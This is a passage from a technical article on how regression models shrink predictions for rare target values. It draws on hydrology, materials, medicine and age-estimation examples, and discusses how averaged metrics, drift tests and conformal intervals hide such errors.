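| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, 64 cells, Swiss rivers | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss rivers | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss and US rivers | 299 | 194 | 110 |
| Hybrid, Swiss rivers | 183 | none | 144 |

More cells and more data raise the ceiling. Training could in principle have produced larger weights $w_i$, but with so few days above 73 mm, they would presumably have reduced the training error very little. The network's *input gate*, a multiplier that controls how much new information enters memory, was another obstacle. In one-day storms, it kept out much of the extra rain, so many memory cells stayed well short of their limits.

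In three catchments with especially strong runoff, a 300-year storm had 39% more rain than a 50-year storm. The LSTM's predicted peak flow rose by only 6%, and the hybrid's by 51%. Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of the rain to run off in bigger storms, because more of the ground is saturated, so the LSTM's response is implausible. But these storms were invented, so there are no measured flows to check the predictions against. On the real weather for the same very wet days, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the hybrid, with a root-mean-square error of 1.08 mm against 1.22 mm.

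Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, compared the hybrid with the LSTM on measured floods in American rivers, after keeping certain high flows out of the training data. Baste and colleagues report that the hybrid was slightly better for the most extreme events, and that the LSTM's simulated extremes had no tail.

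*HydroTuring* (2026) applies a set of physics tests to river models, including a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM. In a series of storms up to ten times the largest one, the LSTM turned only 35 of 526 mm of added rain (7%) into runoff. In a separate test of total runoff, it converted 34% of the rain. The tests used mock inputs for an average catchment, so they don't measure the model's accuracy on any real river, but the flattening is similar to that of the Swiss networks.

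### Forces that come out too small

Chemists use *machine-learned interatomic potentials*, which take the positions of a group of atoms and predict the group's energy and the force on each atom. Developers train these models on quantum-mechanical calculations, mostly of structures close to equilibrium, where forces are small. Larger forces matter when, for instance, an ion moves through a crystal.

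Nearly all of the error here is avoidable. The target is a calculated force that depends only on the kinds and positions of the atoms. The models describe each atom only by its local surroundings, which may leave some ambiguity, but the mean force given that description should be very close to the true force. An ideal model's predictions would therefore have a slope of nearly 1 when regressed on the true values.

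In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three such models on 1,000 compounds from outside the training data. For each compound, they simulated the atoms at 1,000 kelvin, picked ten high-energy arrangements, and fitted a line to the predicted forces plotted against the calculated ones. With all three models, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. In this range, the predictions keep rising with the true force, but too slowly. A linear correction based on a single extra quantum-mechanical calculation removed much of the error, so the models had apparently learned the pattern of the forces better than their magnitude.

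One proposed explanation for the underestimation is a shortage of high-energy structures in the training data. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) supports this. Models trained only on OMat24, which has many structures away from equilibrium, underestimated less in every architecture tested, and further training on near-equilibrium data seemed to bring some of the underestimation back. *PFT* (2026) also attributes the effect to biased data, but *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) considers the underlying physical reasons unknown. The two views are compatible, because changing the data changes the error but doesn't explain why a lack of large forces makes predictions too small instead of merely erratic.

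### Telling these errors from unavoidable shrinkage

Adding rare examples and retraining, the obvious test of whether scarcity causes the errors, also changes how common each target value is. For the ambiguous face, adding 85-year-olds until they are as common as 75-year-olds moves the best prediction from 77 to 80. This reduces the error for 85-year-olds from 8 years to 5 and raises the error for 75-year-olds from 2 to 5, even though the model has learned nothing new about faces.

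Developers can test for scarcity more cleanly by enlarging the whole training set in its original proportions, or by adding only rare examples and reducing the weight of each in the loss to keep the group's total weight constant. If the rare-range error falls, scarcity was part of the problem, but if it doesn't change, the cause is more likely the inputs or the model. The OMat24 result is easier to interpret than most because atomic positions leave little ambiguity about the target value, so a change in frequencies has little effect on which prediction is best.

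Changing the type of model tests whether the model's structure causes the errors. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares several models on data from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Excluding outliers, the ship's fuel use in the test data ranged from 240 to 1,150 litres an hour, but a random forest's predictions ranged only from 445 to 845. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, closely reproduced the observed range, and its predictions followed the line of perfect agreement. Unpredictable fuel use therefore does not explain the forest's narrow range.

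The agreement with the line matters here because noise can also produce a wide range of predictions. The middle half of the forest's predictions lay between 555 and 770 litres, against 430 to 730 for the observations. The predictions were too high as well as too close together, so the forest's error isn't purely shrinkage.

Developers can often check for a suspected ceiling without the comparison. They can look up the highest group average in a tree, or add up the output weights of an LSTM, and see whether the result is above the highest value that users need.

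Comparing the slope with R squared requires only predictions and true values from a test set. Let $s$ be the slope of predictions on true values, and $v$ the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the true values. If the average error is zero,

$$R^2=1-\frac{E[(Y-\hat Y)^2]}{\text{Var}(Y)}=2s-v$$

For the conditional mean, $s=v$, so the slope equals R squared. If the slope is below R squared, then $v<s$ and the predictions vary too little.

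Suppose the wristband model is badly fitted and predicts $100+0.5(x-100)$ for the original gym class, where the best factor is 0.69. Its slope is 0.5, its $v$ is 0.25 × 325/225 = 0.36, and its R squared is 0.64. For people whose true heart rate is 145, its predictions are 22.5 beats too low on average. The conditional mean would be 13.8 too low, so a better fit would remove the other 8.7 beats of error without a better sensor.

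A slope equal to R squared doesn't prove that the remaining error is unavoidable, because a model that ignores useful inputs can pass this test too, just as the best predictor from the worse wristband sensor has a slope and an R squared of 0.36. Both numbers also depend mainly on common cases, so a ceiling that affects 0.01% of days will hardly change them. Checking the cases with the highest predictions separately is more informative. If their true values average well above the predictions, the model is underestimating them by more than the conditional mean would.

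## Why does the failure go unnoticed?

Most scores are averages over all test cases, so a large error in a rare range barely changes them. If range $b$ contains a share $w_b$ of the test cases and has a mean absolute error of $\text{MAE}_b$, the overall figure is

$$\text{MAE}=\sum_b w_b\,\text{MAE}_b$$

Suppose an age-estimation model's test set is 95% adults, for whom the mean absolute error (MAE) is 4 years, and 5% toddlers, for whom it is 20 years. The overall MAE is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.8 years. A second model has an MAE of 3.5 years for adults and 26 years for toddlers, which gives an overall MAE of 4.6 years. The second model ranks better, although its error for toddlers is 30% higher. With these shares, a one-year decrease in the MAE for adults offsets a 19-year increase in the MAE for toddlers.

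### What R squared and correlation hide

R squared compares the mean squared error with the variance of the target, so it is also an average over cases. Suppose a bug in the gym's wristband software caps every prediction at 120 beats per minute. In the original class, only about 5% of predictions would have exceeded 120, and R squared falls from 0.69 to 0.68. But anyone with a true heart rate of 145 now gets a prediction at least 25 beats per minute too low.

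Correlation hides even more, because it stays the same when all predictions move closer to the average by the same factor. Three ways of predicting heart rate from a wristband reading $x$ show this:

| Prediction | Correlation with true heart rate | R squared | Average error at 145 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The raw reading, $x$ | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0 |
| The conditional mean, $100+0.69(x-100)$ | 0.83 | 0.69 | −14 |
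| A badly fitted model, $100+0.5(x-100)$ | 0.83 | 0.64 | −22.5 |

R squared does differ among the three, but it is higher for the badly fitted model than for the raw reading, even though only the raw reading is right on average at 145.

Correlation can hide large errors on rare values even when it is calculated for those values alone. Yang and colleagues calculated it separately for each group of bins, using a model that scores the similarity of two sentences. The correlation was slightly higher in the few-shot bins (0.75) than in the many-shot bins (0.72), although the mean squared error was also higher (0.98 against 0.85). Correlation within a group depends on how widely the group's true values are spread, so a group that covers both ends of the scale can have a high correlation despite large errors. The rarest values also aren't always the worst predicted, since the medium-shot bins in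 the sentence data had the highest mean squared error (1.52).

### Measured errors of untreated models

An untreated model is one whose developers did nothing about the imbalance. Yang and colleagues trained such models on their benchmarks and reported the error by region:

| Benchmark | Measure | Overall | Many-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | MAE, years | 8.06 | 7.23 | 26.33 |
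| AgeDB-DIR | MAE, years | 7.77 | 6.62 | 13.67 |
| SHHS-DIR | MAE, points | 15.36 | 12.47 | 16.94 |
| NYUD2-DIR | root-mean-square error, metres | 1.48 | 0.59 | 2.12 |

The overall error in the IMDB-WIKI-DIR row is oddly low. Yang and colleagues describe the test set as balanced over ages, so an error of 26 years at the rare ages should raise the overall error well above 8 years.

The failure goes unnoticed because few-shot ages make up only about 1% of the test set, or about 110 of 11,022 photographs, so errors on them have little effect on the overall MAE. I inferred this share from the scores. Only a split of about 91% many-shot, 8% medium-shot and 1% few-shot reproduces both the overall MAE of 8.06 and the overall mean squared error of 138, and it also reproduces the geometric mean of the errors. The few-shot photographs add roughly 0.26 years to the overall MAE. Halving their error would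 lower it by 0.13 years, as much as a 2% improvement at the many-shot ages would.

*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* reports that this test set has few photographs of people younger than about 15 or older than about 75. It therefore also scores models by balanced MAE, which gives every age range equal weight, and the untreated model's error rises from 8.06 to 13.92. The balanced scores of the five models it compares are consistent with one another only if few-shot ages make up about a fifth of the age ranges, which means that about a fifth of the ranges has 1% of the test photographs. This is presumably because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training set, and an age with a handful of photographs can't supply many for testing.

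Averaging also hides large errors within the few-shot group. The group's MAE is 26.33 years when each photograph counts equally and 32.78 years when each age range counts equally, so the error in the ranges with the fewest photographs is higher than the per-photograph average. Some of this error may come from mislabeled photographs rather than from the model.

On AgeDB-DIR, the few-shot share is about 8% by a similar calculation. An untreated model in *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025) does better on this benchmark than the 2021 model, with an MAE of 6.69 overall, 5.96 for many-shot ages and 10.69 for few-shot ages. Its few-shot error is still 1.8 times its many-shot error, compared with 2.1 times for the 2021 model.

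The failure is obvious when the test set is balanced. For NYUD2-DIR, Yang and colleagues drew 9,357 test pixels from each distance bin, and the overall error is 2.5 times the many-shot error. But a test set drawn at random from real use won't be balanced, and its overall error will be close to the many-shot error.

Puetz and colleagues measured how much the ordinary average hides in sensor data. They trained untreated networks on nine tasks, ten times each with different random seeds, and compared the MAE with the balanced MAE. Six of the tasks have targets that need little explanation. (PM10 and PM2.5 are airborne particles up to 10 and 2.5 micrometres across.)

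| Target | MAE | Balanced MAE | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery charge | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 1.06 |
| Tyre temperature | 3.11 | 3.43 | 1.10 |
| Heart rate | 4.13 | 5.16 | 1.25 |
| Chemical concentration | 0.056 | 0.093 | 1.67 |
| PM10 | 54.7 | 242.1 | 4.43 |
| PM2.5 | 38.4 | 185.3 | 4.83 |

The ratios for the other three tasks are 1.07, 1.88 and 3.40. So the ordinary MAE is a fair summary for about half of the tasks and a very poor one for a third of them, and the MAE alone doesn't show which tasks it summarizes well.

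For PM10 levels above 600, which would trigger public health warnings, the network is hardly better than a program that always predicts the median training value. For PM2.5, even the few-shot MAE of 160 understates the problem, and it is lower than the balanced MAE over the whole range. The few-shot region runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most of its test cases lie near 300 and dominate the average.

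The overall MAE also varies less between training runs than the error in the rare range. Over the ten PM10 runs, the average many-shot MAE was 38, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6, while the average few-shot MAE was 292 ± 37 and the overall MAE was 55 ± 1.7. If a developer trains a model once, checks the overall MAE and later retrains, that score will barely change, but the error in the rare range may change a lot.

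### True values that arrive late or never

All these figures come from test sets in which every true value is known. After deployment, true values may take weeks to arrive, and rare ones accumulate slowly. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) studies a factory where the chemicals company Merck makes a product for chip manufacturing. Before production of each batch begins, a model predicts a quality measurement from the properties of the raw materials. The factory made about 1,200 batches in five years. If 5% of batches fell in a rare range, the factory would see about one a month and need two and a half years to collect thirty.

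The factory measures its batches, but in other applications the prediction may determine who gets measured. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate potassium levels in the blood from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and orders a blood test only when the model predicts an abnormal level. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have abnormal levels. The model flags 5 of them, along with 5 healthy patients. The hospital tests these 10, confirms the 5 abnormal levels and treats those patients. The other 45 patients with abnormal levels never have a blood test, so the hospital's records contain no sign that the model missed them.

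Testing some patients at random would expose the problem, though inefficiently. About one in 22 of the 990 patients whom the model predicts to be normal is not, so testing 100 of them at random would find four or five missed cases. That is enough to show that the model misses many patients, but too few to measure how large its errors are at different potassium levels.

### Failures that look like ordinary predictions

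*Dist Loss* (Nie, Tang and Hong, 2024) describes this failure in models that estimate potassium levels from ECGs. Levels of 3.5 mmol/L or lower and 5.5 or higher can be life-threatening but are rare in the paper's data. Without a correction for this rarity, a model's predictions cluster heavily in the normal range and seldom fall outside it. A patient with a dangerous level therefore usually gets a prediction that looks like a healthy patient's.

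Simple checks on a model's output flag impossible or unusual numbers, such as a negative age or a heart rate of 400. They can't catch this failure, because shrinkage makes the predictions less unusual than the true values. Comparing this month's predictions with last month's doesn't help either if the model has favoured the normal range since it was deployed.

An alarm that goes off when the prediction is extreme has the same weakness. In the gym class, the conditional mean exceeds 145 only when the wristband reading exceeds 165. For someone whose heart rate is exactly 145, that takes an upward error of more than 20 beats, or two standard deviations of the noise. An alarm for predictions above 145 would therefore detect this person only 2.3% of the time.

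The factory sets control limits, the range within which the quality measurement should stay, at three standard deviations on either side of the process average. Gao and colleagues find that the model's predictions similarly identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended up outside these limits. The model followed the general trend of the measurements well, so someone looking at a plot of predictions and measurements over time might have been satisfied.

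One warning sign doesn't require a true value for each case. If 5% of a hospital's patients have historically had abnormal potassium and the model predicts an abnormal level for 0.5%, it must be missing most of the abnormal cases. Weather forecasters call the ratio of predicted to actual extremes the frequency bias. A low ratio doesn't show poor training, though, because even ideal predictions vary less than the true values.

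### Drift tests on the inputs

Since true values are scarce, many monitoring systems compare new inputs with the training inputs and raise an alarm when they differ. Such *drift tests* work well when the inputs change substantially. For example, a raw-material supplier moved production to a different site during the five years that Gao and colleagues studied. When they reduced the material measurements to two summary dimensions, the batches from before and after the move formed two clearly separate clusters.

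A rise in rare target values can be much harder to see. Under target shift, the new inputs are distributed as

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\int p(x\mid y)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)\,dy$$

which means that the inputs show only a blurred version of the target distribution. In the gym class, the wristband's noise does the blurring. Working backward from the inputs to the targets is therefore hard, and Liu and Guo note that researchers have paid little attention to this problem for continuous targets, compared with classes.

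Suppose people with a heart rate of 145 beats per minute replace 1% of the original gym class. The number of people between 140 and 150 roughly quadruples, but the average wristband reading rises by only 0.45 beats per minute. In a sample of 1,000 people, the average varies by about 0.57 through chance alone, so a test that compares averages is unlikely to detect the change. Counting readings above 145 would work better, since the count should rise from about 6 to about 11, although chance alone often changes such a count by two or three.

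Even if the gym measured every true heart rate immediately, the overall MAE would rise only from 6.6 to 6.7 beats.

A test on the inputs cannot detect a change that leaves no trace in them, as in the example of the ambiguous face. The factory may have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues think unrecorded variables are the most likely cause of the large errors near the control limits, though they also consider scarce training data and poor data quality. If they are right, the recorded inputs for a bad batch may look just like those for a good one.

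Another kind of monitor triggers retraining when prediction errors increase. Gao and colleagues point out that such a monitor acts only after the model has made poor predictions. They recommend retraining on a fixed schedule instead, every five batches in their case. This keeps the model up to date but doesn't show which target range has the large errors.

### Estimating error without true values

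Several methods try to estimate a deployed model's error without waiting for true values. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common one, *importance weighting*. Developers take old cases with known true values and weight each one by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so that inputs that have become more common count for more. The weighted average error on the old cases is the estimate for the new ones. The paper notes that this and similar methods usually assume that the distribution of the target for a given input, $P(Y\mid X)$, hasn't changed.

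Target shift generally violates this assumption, and the estimate can then be far too optimistic. In the harder gym class, heart rates average 130 rather than 100, and the old model predicts about 9 beats too low at every reading. Its true mean squared error in this class is 154, which is the 69 from before the shift plus 85, the square of that average error. Importance weighting still gives 69. It correctly gives more weight to old cases with high readings, but those cases come from the easier class, where people with a reading of 145 had an average heart rate of 131, as the model predicts, rather than the 140 of the harder class.

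In this example, the drift tests would detect the 30-beat rise in the average reading, but the error estimate would suggest that the model is still predicting well.

Most of these methods also estimate a single overall figure, so even a perfect estimate would have the weaknesses of an average. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict how well a new model performs on a whole unlabelled dataset. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) deals with regression but tracks only the overall mean squared error. It also tests its monitor on simulated changes in the inputs, assuming that the relation between input and target stays the same near the training data. If the error doubled for 5% of cases but fell slightly for the rest, neither method would show the increase.

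The averaging problem can even affect how researchers judge the monitors. Suppose a monitor estimates a detector's error rate in 100 situations, and the true rate is 1% in 95 of them and 20% in the other five. A monitor that always outputs 1% is useless, but its estimates are off by less than one percentage point on average. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) addresses this by grouping situations by the detector's true error rate and scoring the monitors by balanced MAE, so the situations in which the detector fails count as much as the easy ones.

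### Prediction intervals with a valid average

Instead of a single number, a model can output an interval that should contain the true value, say, 90% of the time. The share of true values that fall inside is the *coverage*. It seems natural to expect wide intervals where a model is unreliable, which would warn users about rare cases. But coverage is another average:

$$0.95\times 92.1\%+0.05\times 50\%\approx 90\%$$

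Prediction intervals can cover 90% of true values overall, as intended, and still miss half of those in a rare range that makes up 5% of cases. They could miss all of them if they covered 94.7% of the other cases.

*Conformal prediction* is a popular way of producing such intervals because it works with any model and guarantees the overall coverage. In its simplest form, developers set aside some cases with known true values and calculate the size of the model's error on each. They then find the value $q$ that 90% of these errors don't exceed, with a small correction for the limited number of cases. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $q$. The guarantee requires only that the new case comes from the same population as the cases set aside, in the sense that its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. Most of the cases set aside have common target values,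 so these cases largely determine $q$.

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, measured the consequences for a model that predicts deaths from armed conflict. The target is the number of deaths in one country in one month. About 87% of the values are zero, and the top 1% account for nearly three quarters of all deaths. They split the data at random 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals by several methods:

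| Method | Overall coverage | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bootstrap (resampled past errors) | 90% | 100% | 29% |
| Poisson distribution | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Log-normal distribution | 94% | 99% | 63% |

Every method meets the overall target, but each misses between a third and nearly three quarters of the months with deaths. The random split ignores chronological order, which makes the task easier than real forecasting. Randahl and colleagues report that standard intervals failed in the same way when they split the data by date.

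Classification has the same problem. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) examines 90% conformal predictions for chemical compounds that belong to one of two classes. The predictions covered 89.4% of the smaller class when it made up 46% of the compounds, but only 38.9% when it made up 16%. On another dataset they covered 4.2%, although each test there included only about 28 compounds from the smaller class.

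Sound prediction intervals can still have low coverage of rare true values. In the gym class, the best fixed-width interval around the conditional mean is ±13.7 beats, and it covers exactly 90% of people at *every* wristband reading. Among people whose true heart rate is 100, the same intervals cover 95%, but coverage falls to 74% at 130 and 49% at 145. The prediction for someone at 145 averages 131, so the upper end of the interval is below 145 about half the time.

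Randahl and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 cases drawn from a log-normal distribution. Intervals based on the correct type of distribution covered 90% of cases overall but 82% of those in the highest quarter of true values. Standard conformal intervals covered only 64% of that quarter. Even intervals based on the correct type of distribution therefore lose some coverage there, but the fixed width of standard intervals makes the loss much larger.

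Prediction intervals can cover too few cases even in a group defined by predicted values instead of true ones. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) sorts test cases into quarters by predicted strength, which is available as soon as the model makes a prediction. Standard 90% conformal intervals are valid overall, but their coverage ranges from 76% to 98% across the quarters. They cover too few cases in the quarter with the highest predictions because their width is constant, while the model's errors are larger for strong steels. Adjusting the width to the expected size of the error made the intervals about 170 megapascals wide in that quarter and 65 to 72 elsewhere, which narrowed the range of coverage to between 87% and 94%.

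Developers can also calibrate intervals separately for each range of target values. Since the true value of a new case is unknown, Randahl and colleagues test every possible value. For a candidate of 100 deaths, for instance, they look at the model's errors on past months with death counts in the same range. They keep the candidate if its distance from the prediction is within the limit that covers 90% of those errors. The values they keep form the interval, which may have gaps. These intervals contained the true value 90% of the time, both for months with deaths and for months without.

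This method widens the intervals, and they tend to get wider as the user chooses more ranges. Each range also needs enough past cases to estimate its own limit. In the simulation, using two ranges raised coverage of the highest quarter only from 64% to 80%, because the upper range still combined that quarter with more common values. Coverage reached 90% only with four ranges. *pintervals* (2026) presents free software for this method, with voter turnout as an example, but developers have to know about the problem before they look for the software. *Uncertainty-Aware Solar Flare Regression* (2026) predicts the strength of eruptions on the Sun. Its coverage falls below 90% in the lowest and highest bins, and it leaves calibration by bin to future work.

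Some checks for uneven coverage would not detect this kind. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict which intervals will miss the true value. If the classifier does better than always predicting a 10% chance of a miss, coverage must vary between inputs. This test would detect the problem with the strong steels. It would find nothing in the gym class, because coverage there is 90% at every reading, even though the intervals miss half of the people whose true value is 145.

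Intervals made the factory's predictions more useful. Gao and colleagues flagged a batch whenever its 90% conformal interval crossed a control limit, and this identified about 80% of the batches that ended up outside the limits, compared with 1.9% for the predictions alone. Part of this gain comes from flagging more batches, so the rule's practical value depends on how many good batches it also flags. The intervals contained the true value for more than 90% of batches overall, but for less than 90% of batches with true values near the upper limit, so the stated confidence level did not guarantee how many bad batches the intervals would catch.

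Gao and colleagues suggest that factories monitor coverage over a sliding window of recent batches and raise an alarm if it drops below 90%. This requires measured true values and would detect a general decline in the model, but it is far too insensitive for a rare range. In a window of 100 batches with five rare ones, a fall in rare-range coverage from 50% to zero lowers overall coverage by 2.5 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by 3.

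## How should errors be reported by target range?

An average over all test cases gives rare values little weight, so developers need to group the cases by true value and report each group's errors separately. They must choose the ranges and what to report for each, and find enough test cases for reliable figures. Many also want a single score for ranking models. Every score described here groups or weights cases by true value, and whether that is fair to a good model is a separate dispute.

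### Choosing the ranges

Most research on deep imbalanced regression groups target values by their number of training examples, using the few-shot, medium-shot and many-shot bins of Yang and colleagues, usually with cut-offs at 20 and 100 examples. These bins are useful to a researcher studying how error depends on the amount of data, but less helpful to a doctor deciding how far to trust a prediction, because users rarely know the training counts.

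Bins of equal width don't depend on the training set. Puetz and colleagues set the width by the Freedman–Diaconis rule, a standard formula for histograms:

$$w=\frac{2\,\text{IQR}}{N^{1/3}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, and IQR, the interquartile range, is the width of the range containing the middle half of the test targets. For 1,000 people from the original gym class, the IQR is about 20 beats per minute, so the bins are about 4 beats wide. There are about 24 bins, and the outermost ones contain only one or two people each. Developers who follow the rule can't choose boundaries that flatter their model, but the boundaries don't depend on what users need. The bins also extend from the lowest test value to the highest, so a single photograph mislabeled as age 186 would get its own bin.

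For a deployed model, the most useful range boundaries are values at which a decision changes. A hospital that estimates potassium could use three ranges: 3.5 mmol/L or lower, 5.5 or higher, and everything in between. *Imbalanced regression and extreme value prediction* (Ribeiro and Moniz, 2020) treats nitrogen dioxide levels above 150 micrograms per cubic metre as dangerous, so 150 would be a natural boundary for a pollution model. For some products, an accuracy rule already sets the ranges.

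A report that uses a threshold should include the size of the errors as well as the number of predictions on the wrong side. Ribeiro and Moniz give the example of a true value of 151 and two models that predict 149 and 200. Only 200 is on the correct side of the threshold, but 149 is much closer to the true value. If only the side counted, a third model that predicted exactly 151 would get the same credit as the one that predicted 200.

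A wide range can hide larger errors at its extreme, since most of the cases above 5.5 may be only slightly above it. A plot of error against true value in narrower bins can show whether the error keeps growing at higher values. Developers should also fix the ranges before they look at the errors, because the choice of ranges can change which model scores best.

### What to report in each range

Four numbers are usually enough for each target range. The *signed error* is the average of prediction minus true value, and shows whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. The mean absolute error (MAE) shows how large the errors are on average, regardless of direction. The *large-error rate* is the share of cases whose error exceeds a limit that users care about. The number of test cases shows how reliable the other three numbers are.

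Here is such a report for the best predictor in the original gym class, the conditional mean, with 10,000 test people and a limit of 15 beats:

| True heart rate | Test cases | Signed error | MAE | Errors above 15 beats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 70 | 228 | +11 | 11.3 | 28% |
| 70 to 85 | 1,359 | +6 | 7.8 | 11% |
| 85 to 115 | 6,827 | 0 | 5.9 | 4% |
| 115 to 130 | 1,359 | −6 | 7.8 | 11% |
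| Above 130 | 228 | −11 | 11.3 | 28% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0 | 6.6 | 7% |

For true heart rates above 130, the signed error is nearly as large as the MAE because almost all of the predictions are too low. Between 85 and 115, the predictions are too high as often as they are too low. Adding 11 beats to the prediction for everyone whose heart rate is above 130 would help, but this correction can't be applied because their true heart rates aren't known when the model makes its prediction.

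The large-error rate adds information that the MAE lacks. An age model that is wrong by 4 years for everyone has the same MAE as one that is exactly right for 90% of people and wrong by 40 years for the rest. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 report had an MAE of 4.3 years and a large-error rate of 33% at a five-year limit.

If an action is triggered when a prediction crosses a threshold, the rate of wrong actions belongs in the report too. NIST's report cards for age-estimation software show the MAE by age interval and the error rates for a "challenge age", such as 25. A false positive is a person younger than the challenge age whom the software estimates to be at least that old. NIST plots these rates separately for people of different true ages, because mistaking a 16-year-old for a 25-year-old is a much worse error than mistaking a 24-year-old for one.

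Puetz and colleagues also use a diagnostic that helps interpret large errors. For each training example, they find the 20 examples with the most similar inputs and divide the variance of those examples' targets by the variance of all training targets. A ratio near 0 means that similar inputs have similar targets. The ratio stays below 0.02 for battery charge, so nearly all of the error there should be avoidable. For PM10, it is about 0.1 at low pollution levels but exceeds 3.5 at the highest levels, where similar inputs have very different targets. Some of the large errors at those levels are probably unavoidable with the available inputs, although the ratio depends on how the method measures similarity.

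### Scores by training count

The few-shot MAE is the average absolute error over all test cases whose true value falls in a few-shot bin:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{few}}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{few}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{few-shot}}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

The medium-shot and many-shot scores have the same form. Puetz and colleagues point out that the cut-offs of 20 and 100 come from classification, where each class has a natural count. On a continuous scale, the count depends on the bin width. Two neighbouring ages with 12 photographs each are few-shot in one-year bins, but together they make a medium-shot two-year bin.

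Fixed cut-offs can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose half of the few-shot test photographs are at ages with 15 training photographs and a mean error of 20 years, and the other half are at ages with 5 and a mean error of 30 years. The few-shot MAE is 25 years. The developers then double the training set, and the errors fall to 19 and 29 years. The first group now has 30 training photographs per age and counts as medium-shot. Only the second group is still few-shot, so the few-shot MAE rises to 29 years, although the model has improved at every age.

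Some datasets have no bins in one of the groups. In Puetz and colleagues' sensor tasks, battery charge has nearly 200,000 training examples and no medium-shot or few-shot bins, while tyre temperature has 1,384 examples and no many-shot bins. The few-shot group can also combine targets from opposite ends of the scale. In the gym class, people below 70 and people above 130 would both be in the rare group, and their signed errors of +11 and −11 would average to zero.

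The other problem is that three scores don't produce a ranking. Puetz and colleagues demonstrate this with four artificial models whose errors depend only on $d$, the distance between the true value and the training mean. They scale $d$ so that it equals 1 at a distance of 40% of the whole target range. The last three columns follow from their formulas:

| Model | Size of the error | At the mean ($d=0$) | At $d=0.5$ | At $d=1$ |
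| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, fails at the extremes | $0.5+10d^2$ | 0.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| B, mediocre everywhere | $2.5+0.3d^2$ | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| C, good everywhere | $1.0+0.3d^2$ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| D, good at the extremes | $0.5+10e^{-3d}$ | 10.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The order from best to worst is A, C, B, D at the mean and D, C, B, A at $d=1$. In the example, D has the lowest error in the medium-shot and few-shot regions and the highest in the many-shot region. Someone who reads only the scores for rare values would choose D, even though its error at the most common values is ten times that of C.

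Averaging the three regional scores gives an arbitrary ranking. It puts D (2.13) ahead of B (2.88) because it weights each region equally, regardless of how much of the target range the region covers.

### Balanced MAE

*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* introduced the balanced version of the MAE for this kind of problem. It divides the target range into $K$ equal bins, calculates the MAE in each, and averages the results:

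$$\text{bMAE}=\frac{\text{MAE}_1+\text{MAE}_2+\dots+\text{MAE}_K}{K}$$

where $\text{MAE}_1$ is the MAE of the test cases in the first bin, and so on. The same calculation works for ranges of unequal width. For the two age models in the earlier example, with MAEs of 4 years for adults and 20 for toddlers, and of 3.5 and 26, the balanced MAEs are 12 and 14.75. The first model is now ahead, although its overall MAE is slightly higher.

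MAE and balanced MAE can also rank real models differently. In the paper's comparison on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, one model has a lower MAE than another (7.79 years against 8.12) but a higher balanced MAE (13.09 against 12.66).

For the four artificial models, balanced MAE reverses the order of B and D. If the training mean lies in the middle of the target range, the balanced MAEs are about 1.2 for C, 2.7 for B, 3.1 for D and 5.7 for A. D has a higher balanced MAE than B because it predicts poorly over a wide part of the range around the mean, and balanced MAE weights each part of the range by its width.

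To test how stable these rankings are, Puetz and colleagues started with test cases spread evenly over the target range, then gradually changed the mix until 95% of the cases came from a distribution with a peak. Ordinary MAE produced three different orders of the models, while balanced MAE produced only one. The stability of balanced MAE follows almost directly from its definition, because each artificial model has a fixed error at every target value. In a real test set, the cases within a bin can also become easier or harder to predict, which would change balanced MAE.

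The score still depends on the ranges. The raw wristband reading has an MAE of 8.0 beats at every true heart rate, so its balanced MAE is 8.0 for any choice of ranges. For the conditional mean, the five ranges in the report above give

$$\frac{11.3+7.8+5.9+7.8+11.3}{5}\approx 8.8$$

With only three ranges (below 85, 85 to 115, and above 115), the most extreme people are grouped with less extreme ones, and the result is 7.5. The raw reading therefore scores better than the alternative with five ranges but worse with three. Neither choice is wrong, but a developer who saw both results could choose the number of ranges that favours the model they prefer.

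Narrow bins reduce this dependence. Puetz and colleagues compared their binned score with a version that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The two agreed to within 5% when there were at least 2,000 test cases. But the formula is undefined for a bin without test cases, and a bin with one case counts as much as a bin with thousands.

### Dividing by the error of a constant

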